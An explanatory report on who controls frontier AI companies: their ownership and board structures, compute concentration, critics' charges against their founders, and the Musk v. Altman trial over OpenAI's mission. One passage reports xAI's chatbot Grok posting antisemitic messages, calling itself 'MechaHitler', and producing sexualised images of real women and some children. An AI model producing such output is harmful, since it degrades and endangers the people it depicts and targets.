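# Corporate control of frontier AI and the dispute over its founders' motives

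## Who controls frontier AI and what critics say of the people in charge

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies able to build them. As of December 2026, five American companies lead the field: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google, through Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook, through Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceX, the rocket company that took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI start-up. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Control is concentrated in a few people inside these companies, who decide what to build, when to release it and who may use it.

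Several of those people have said publicly that the technology could wipe out humanity. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority and ranking that risk with "pandemics and nuclear war". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed it, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and hundreds of other researchers and executives. Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

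In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quoted in April 2026. Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "humanity needs to wake up". All three went on building AI in competition with one another. Critics have several explanations for this, most of them unflattering. Defenders reply that the warnings are honest and that careful people ought to be at the front. The leaders' motives would matter less if somebody else could reliably stop them.

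### Who can overrule the leaders

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which picks, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic describes this default when explaining why it wanted a different structure, and none of the other four American developers quite follows it either.

The most common departure from ordinary shareholder control is to sell the public shares with few votes while the founders keep most of the voting power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Big investors have opposed the practice for years, though it hasn't obviously cost them money. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with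 two classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns are not evidence that anyone checked the founders' judgment about safety.

Meta is the clearest case of control by one person. Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive, and his shares, which carry ten votes each, give him a majority of the votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind but sold it to Google in 2014, and he now works for Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Of the three company leaders who signed the 2023 statement, only Hassabis reports to another executive. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes and can replace the board.

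Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and held most of its votes while the company was private. Investors in its June 2026 public offering bought Class A common stock, the class offered in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

OpenAI has no controlling founder. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation holds only 26% of the equity, but it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, at the end of a restructuring that became one of Musk's grievances against the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety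 thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security questions, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

On paper, the Foundation has a lot of power to say no, but its weakness is that nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners who want the attorneys general to be tougher. If the Foundation voted on whether to remove the company's board, most of its directors would be voting on their own seats. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The Foundation appointed Christiano in September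 2026 and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

The routine decision to release a model is made at a lower level. Like its main rivals, OpenAI has a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that, under this policy, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The safety committee can step in afterwards if it chooses to.

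The one real test of a board against a leader in this industry began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but employees revolted, investors pressured the company, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence of whether a board could stop a dangerous release.

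Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. When the company went public in November 2026, it had five classes of stock, and the two that matter most for control consist of a single share each. The seven co-founders jointly own the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide but no claim on profits. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust uses it to choose four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

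Amazon and Google own large amounts of Anthropic stock, but their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. As Lichtenberg notes, Anthropic told these investors in its prospectus that they generally would not be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

Four directors chosen by the Trust could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei, though it is unclear whether they would. The current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, described the design to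 Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. After a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of these powers has been tested in a dispute.

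In China, the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded and controls DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI with venture capital. Alibaba is a listed company, but a partnership of its senior managers can nominate most of the directors. The Chinese state has authority over all three and requires a security review before a company offers a chatbot to the public, which is more direct control than any American leader faces.

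### What it costs to stay in the group

The group is small mainly because the hardware is expensive. AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, which analysts count in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power each of the five American developers was using at the end of 2025. The estimates are based on disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and Epoch AI's own study of data centers, and their ranges are wide.

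| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
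| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX runs its own data centers |

The ranges overlap so much that the first two could easily be in the opposite order. The growth is clearer, at least for OpenAI, the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. Its capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Chips also improved, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in that time. A newcomer would have needed about 100,000 chips to match OpenAI in 2023 and 1.7 million by the end of 2025.

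Ownership of the chips is more concentrated still. In a separate dataset Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data miss some owners, so the exact share is uncertain. Google alone holds around a quarter of everything sold since 2022, most of it chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

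OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most powerful AI developers in the world, but they rent nearly all of their computing hardware. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and owns part of it. SpaceX, another competitor, now rents data-center capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Even a supplier with no vote at Anthropic can influence what Anthropic is able to train, though using that influence would mean losing a very large customer.

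Few companies try to build frontier AI because of the sums involved. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital equipment in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. At that level, it would take about twelve years of revenue to cover the $800 billion, so the plan only makes sense if revenue keeps growing very fast.

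Investors evidently expect that it will. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The underwriters then exercised an option on another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) reported a total of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when the sale closed, which comes to about $93.5 billion.

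The developers' reported revenues are not directly comparable. In April 2026, Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue was $30 billion and OpenAI's was $25 billion. Platformer explained that Anthropic includes the share of sales it later pays to its cloud partners, while OpenAI excludes Microsoft's share. American accounting rules allow both methods.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Marcin Marciniak describes how this concentration reinforces itself. A company with plenty of computing power can build better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for the next round of chips. High fixed costs also favour anyone who can reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Marciniak is a physicist reviewing other people's research, and he doesn't measure the mechanism he describes, but the spending figures fit it well.

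However, Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI computing power does not go to the frontier laboratories, so the chips for another competitor exist. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, and the top laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

### A company, a market, a technology

People who complain that a few men "control AI" may mean different things. Control of a company is the power to choose its leader and settle its decisions, which Zuckerberg has at Meta. Control of a market is power over prices, supplies and who gets to compete, and the big cloud companies have a good deal of it. The model developers have less, since a customer unhappy with Claude can buy from OpenAI or Google. However, Marciniak warns that several competing models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip.

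No single company has the power to decide whether a frontier AI capability gets built and on what terms people may use it. If Amodei refused to build a particular system, Altman or Zuckerberg or Liang could still build it. The closest thing to such control is what Marciniak calls private governance, where a company's terms of service work like public rules. He thinks the danger is greatest when the service is important to ordinary life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. By that test, a company's size alone is not a problem. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude was about this kind of rule-making.

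The leaders of frontier AI companies have firm control of their companies but little control of the technology, since a chief executive can order a delay but cannot make rivals wait. This produces race dynamics, the competitive pressure that leads each developer to move faster, or spend less on safety, than it would without rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Markov Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes this pressure as a risk amplifier, meaning that it makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe, because companies release systems before testing them properly.

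The companies usually respond with safety commitments, which are public promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure or pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a set of them at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Courts can rarely enforce such promises, and companies can usually rewrite their own.

Binding law is the obvious alternative, but it risks regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules or the regulator in its own favour. Capture needn't involve bribery. A hypothetical licensing rule that cost $50 million to comply with would put a start-up out of business but only inconvenience Google, whose lawyers might support the rule in good faith.

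### The charges against the founders

The public seems to have taken the warnings seriously. Platformer cites an early 2026 survey in which a majority of American voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be mostly harmful. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. These findings are about the technology, not the people selling it. A voter could fear superintelligence and still trust Altman or Amodei to handle it, or could consider the technology harmless but think its makers are dishonest.

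The linguist Emily Bender treats talk of all-powerful AI, whether hopeful or fearful, as hype. On this view, talk of danger is advertising, because investors and customers conclude that a product that might end the world must be very impressive. Anyone who holds this view can point to Altman's remark at a 2015 conference that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

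Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, argues that speculation about future superintelligence draws attention and money away from people AI companies are already harming, such as badly paid data workers and the targets of biased software.

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, saying they were spreading fear to get rules that would shut out competitors. LeCun had a stake too, because Meta was giving its models away at the time and strict licensing would have hurt that strategy.

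The charge that talk of safety hides a wish for power has come from inside the industry. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told her staff in a memo quoted by Platformer that Anthropic was trading on fear, restriction and the belief that "a small group of elites should control AI". Her memo is weak evidence for the charge, since she was rallying a sales force against its main competitor. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic. But many people with no commercial interest have the same worry about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman says he does not want power over AI to become too concentrated.

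Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, accepts that the leaders "were being honest" about new risks, but finds this more damning than insincerity. He writes that Altman spent a decade warning about AI and now uses OpenAI's money to fight efforts to put the company under democratic oversight. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The broader charge, that leaders sincerely believe AI is dangerous but race to build it anyway, also applies to Anthropic.

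Some of these accusations rule each other out. If Altman invented the danger to sell a product, he cannot also be sincerely racing toward something he fears. A founder who wants to rule through AI must believe that the technology is enormously powerful, which Bender considers hype. Gebru's complaint is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be right even if every founder is honest. LeCun's could also be right in part, since a person can believe that a rule is needed and still profit from it. Much of the evidence that supports one critic therefore weakens another. Proof that Altman was truly frightened in 2015 would answer the charge of false advertising, but it would raise the harder question of why he then founded OpenAI.

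## OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and the trial over the company's mission

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would get start-up-style pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

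The email became public because Musk later sued Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages from the court record and from posts in which OpenAI defended itself. The founders wrote them years before they had a lawsuit or a fortune to fight over, so the messages are better evidence of their intentions than their trial testimony. But the collection is incomplete, because each side chose what to release for its own reasons.

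### A nonprofit to beat Google

Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent in the field. He said OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His emails from the time fit that account. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now OpenAI's president, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news.

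OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent any one company from controlling AI, but they also wanted to develop it before Google, the leading company. That would take a great deal of money and probably some secrecy, which made it harder to keep AI out of one company's control.

In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. By November he had settled on a different board, and he said the bylaws would require its consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. Musk thought it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", an ordinary company alongside a charity. He suggested this before OpenAI existed, which weakens his later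 claim that its turn to profit was a betrayal.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit raised far less. According to OpenAI's figures in Fortune (2024), less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

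The founders were also less committed to openness than OpenAI's name suggests. In January 2016 the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" meant everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", but ten years later his lawyers complained to a jury that OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology.

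### The struggle for control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more computing power. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, but the founders were unlikely to raise money on that scale from donations.

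Musk agreed that the structure might have to change. On 13 July 2017 Brockman told Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk who later joined OpenAI's board and had children with Musk, about a conversation in which Musk had said the nonprofit was right for the early days but might no longer be. A week later Brockman sent Musk a plan for a for-profit company starting in 2018, followed at an unknown date by a "government project". So the men who later met in court over the for-profit all favoured one in 2017, but they fought over who would run it.

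Brockman understood that Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the equity. Brockman and Sutskever wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person could have absolute control of AGI. When Zilis passed on their questions in August, Musk found them "very annoying" and told her to encourage the pair to start a company. In September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

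On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk, on Brockman's behalf as well as his own, to say that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced Sutskever and Brockman that it was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in building a company where Musk could do the same.

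The email was nearly as critical of Altman. It said his desire to be chief executive was hard to understand because his stated reasons had changed. It asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. It also acknowledged that the prospect of making money within two or three years had swayed the senders' own decisions.

The founders' argument about who might become a dictator was private and not meant for customers, which is strong evidence that Sutskever and Brockman, at least, took the technology seriously. Altman's early emails are weaker evidence, because he was asking Musk, who feared AI, to pay for a laboratory. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for *The New Yorker*, says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that fear also helped with recruitment, because many of the best researchers were frightened and Altman told them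 he was as frightened as they were.

Musk answered the September email within ten minutes. He wrote that he would give no more money until the others made a firm commitment to stay with the nonprofit, because otherwise he would be "a fool" funding their start-up for free. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Zilis then told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it too. These assurances became important at the trial because Musk had said in writing that his money depended on them.

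The founders still needed money. In January 2018 they discussed an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, but Musk refused to support it. He wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, Musk's car company, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow", so that self-driving cars would pay for the research. Musk forwarded the idea to Brockman and Sutskever, saying that Tesla was the only path with even a small hope of matching Google.

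Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI. He called the moral high ground its biggest tool and wrote that keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit and refusing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk left the board in February 2018. The following month, a year before OpenAI adopted a capped-profit structure, Zilis told him that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested.

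### Microsoft's money and the board's revolt

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The deal weakened an unusual promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if it came close to building AGI first. Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, had argued for this "merge and assist" clause and made it his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation. Microsoft had a large stake in winning the race that the clause was meant to give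 OpenAI a way out of.

Microsoft's influence grew with its investment. In 2016 Musk had said that a Microsoft offer of cheap computing made him feel "nauseous", because it required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, and Altman got that condition dropped. By January 2023 the deal was much larger. Fortune (2023), which had seen the documents, reported that OpenAI would in effect hand over control to Microsoft until it had repaid more than Microsoft's capital. The nonprofit's board was still formally in charge, and ten months later it fired Altman.

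Sutskever, one of the directors who had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He had also compiled memos, one of which opens by listing things of which Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern", starting with "Lying". When Altman returned, two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. The outside investigation that followed produced no written report, so the public never saw how the investigators reached their conclusions.

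### The departures of 2024

In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, though nobody could sue to enforce the promise. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was to work out how to keep AI far smarter than people from disempowering or killing them. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. *The New Yorker* found that the team had received only around 1% or 2% of the computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

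The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision for taking back equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. He may have signed without reading closely. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it released former employees from the terms.

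Under the agreements, many former employees stood to lose a fortune by speaking, so the silence of most of them before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had little to complain about.

### What the nonprofit kept and lost

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. The reorganisation it completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of the company's board and able to halt a release.

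The Foundation's main loss was financial. Under the old design it had a claim on everything above the investors' caps, which would have been worth most if AGI made OpenAI extremely rich. The new company has ordinary shares and no caps. The Foundation's 26% stake was then worth about $130 billion, and it has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation is probably better off with shares if OpenAI merely becomes a very large company, because under the caps investors might have taken nearly everything. But if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, the Foundation will have given up the claim to returns above the caps, which the founders had cared about most.

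It also lost some authority. Its board used to decide alone when OpenAI had built AGI, a decision that would have cut off Microsoft's rights to later technology. An independent panel must now confirm any AGI announcement. The business is also no longer bound to put the mission ahead of profit, except on safety and security questions.

### What *The New Yorker* reported

Ronan Farrow and Marantz published their investigation in April 2026, after interviewing more than 100 people. They had Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei had kept at OpenAI. Amodei had written that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

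Amodei and Sutskever now run competitors to OpenAI, but Amodei wrote his notes before Anthropic existed, and Sutskever compiled his memos while he was still an OpenAI director. Neither was competing with Altman for customers at the time, though either could have been wrong about him or have had a personal grudge.

Marantz says there were many small episodes but no single conclusive piece of evidence. Some were trivial, such as Altman apparently telling colleagues that he was a champion ping-pong player when he was one of the worst in the office. Altman says this was probably a joke. Others were serious, including allegations that he misled directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. Farrow says most of the people he and Marantz spoke to felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. But he doesn't think Altman is especially Machiavellian. He finds it more plausible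 that Altman is a people-pleaser who tells different groups what they want to hear.

In 2017, Brockman proposed that OpenAI make money by playing world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war that included China and Russia, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at OpenAI, had earlier presented ways to avert a global arms race over AI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, called Brockman's plan "a prisoner's dilemma" that made it dangerous for any country not to pay. Citing documents from the time, the magazine reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed quitting.

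OpenAI calls that description "ridiculous" and says that people only discussed, in general terms, how to encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman's July 2017 email to Musk, which refers to an unexplained "government project", confirms that he was thinking about governments as a later stage for OpenAI, but it does not mention a bidding war. The claim that executives took one seriously is based on the magazine's documents and on former employees, some of whom have since joined a rival.

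Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". He responded at more length on his blog a few days after publication, by which time someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as saying he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" and had handled himself badly with the old board. He also said he was proud of refusing to give Musk unilateral control. He did not address the magazine's allegations one by one, so most of the specific claims about his honesty remain his word against that of his former colleagues.

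### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed the suit in 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. He brought claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. To prove the breach, he had to show that the founders' dealings with him had created a legal duty to use his gifts for a charitable purpose and that the defendants had violated it. The unjust enrichment claim was that Altman and Brockman had profited improperly.

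News outlets' figures for the damages Musk sought ranged from $134 billion to more than $180 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm. Musk also wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their positions.

Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private journal, where Brockman wrote that he "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight". He predicted that Musk would correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted the for-profit, but without Musk. Local News Matters reports that Gonzalez Rogers cited this evidence in January 2026 when she refused to end the case before trial. Another entry described a "path to 1B". Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion, testified that a billion dollars was the sort of outcome that would have made the work worthwhile.

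Musk's lawyers also attacked Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among the executives. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the OpenAI Foundation was in charge only in name and had hired no employees until a month before the trial. He conceded that the Foundation had plenty of money but said this was no defense, just as a bank robber can't defend himself by pointing out how much he left in the vault.

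OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came without conditions. Its best evidence was the correspondence from 2017 and 2018, in which Musk negotiated for control of a for-profit company and then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk conceded on the stand that he had supported a for-profit arm, but said he objected to "stealing the charity" by letting that arm overshadow the nonprofit. Altman testified that Musk had wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk demanded initial control in his own email, but the detail about his children depends on someone's memory of a conversation.

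Zilis had carried information between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until 2023, so the company could argue that Musk had known for years what it was doing.

Musk lost the case on that argument. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. He had three years to file, and they concluded that he had known about the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021, according to Capital Brief. The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been prepared to dismiss "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

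On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, so neither side can claim that the court agreed with it about the mission. Musk still wrote afterwards that there was "no question" the two had stolen a charity and that the only question was when, according to The Decoder (2026).

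The timing finding damages Musk's account in one respect, because someone who knew what was happening in 2021 was not still being deceived in 2023. The finding does not cover the public, for whose benefit the charity existed. Even a full ruling would have addressed only legal duties. Before the verdict, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn wrote that most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak. But even if the founders owed Musk nothing in law, they could still have misled him, and Brockman's journal suggests they did.

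The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that private individuals are an unreliable way to enforce nonprofits' promises. A donor can miss a deadline, run out of money or settle. The attorneys general can act without waiting for a donor to sue, and they got OpenAI to leave its nonprofit in control, which Musk's suit did not achieve.

Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge suggested that the question of when Musk knew was a factual one. The dismissal removed one obstacle to OpenAI's planned share offering, which the company has since delayed for other reasons.

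### Musk as critic and competitor

Musk was warning about AI before OpenAI existed, and his private emails match his public statements from the time. His conduct as a developer is harder to reconcile with those warnings. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada earlier that month. A pause would have given his new company time to catch up, although more than a thousand other people signed the letter, and most of them had no start-up that would benefit.

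xAI was for-profit from the beginning. It started as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, in the same year that Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. It also went to court to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A district judge refused to suspend the law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision.

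xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a poor safety record. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update. The same week it released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report its main rivals usually publish, and took more than a month to produce one. Around the start of 2026 people on X used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, until regulators in several countries opened investigations.

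Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety for Grok 4 "completely irresponsible". He acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, but that didn't affect whether he was right, because anyone could check that xAI hadn't published a safety report for the model.

The same reasoning applies to much of the evidence against OpenAI. Musk did not write Brockman's journal or Sutskever's memos, and his wish to hurt a competitor cannot change their contents. It could affect which passages his lawyers read aloud, but OpenAI had the documents and good reason to supply any missing context. The speaker's interest matters much more where there is no document, as with Altman's more damaging conversations. This also applies to Altman's testimony about Musk.

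OpenAI tried to prove at trial that Musk had sued to attack a competitor, but Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the messages it offered because its lawyers had submitted them too late, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's company xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of inducing a former engineer to steal trade secrets, but a judge in San Francisco dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI had done so, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

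Musk's interest as a rival matters most in judging the remedy he sought. He asked for nothing for himself, but removing Altman and Brockman and undoing the restructuring would have badly disrupted OpenAI, xAI's strongest competitor. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she suspected a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. Brockman and Sutskever had raised much the same objection with him in 2017.

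## Anthropic's case for joining the race, and its changing safety policy

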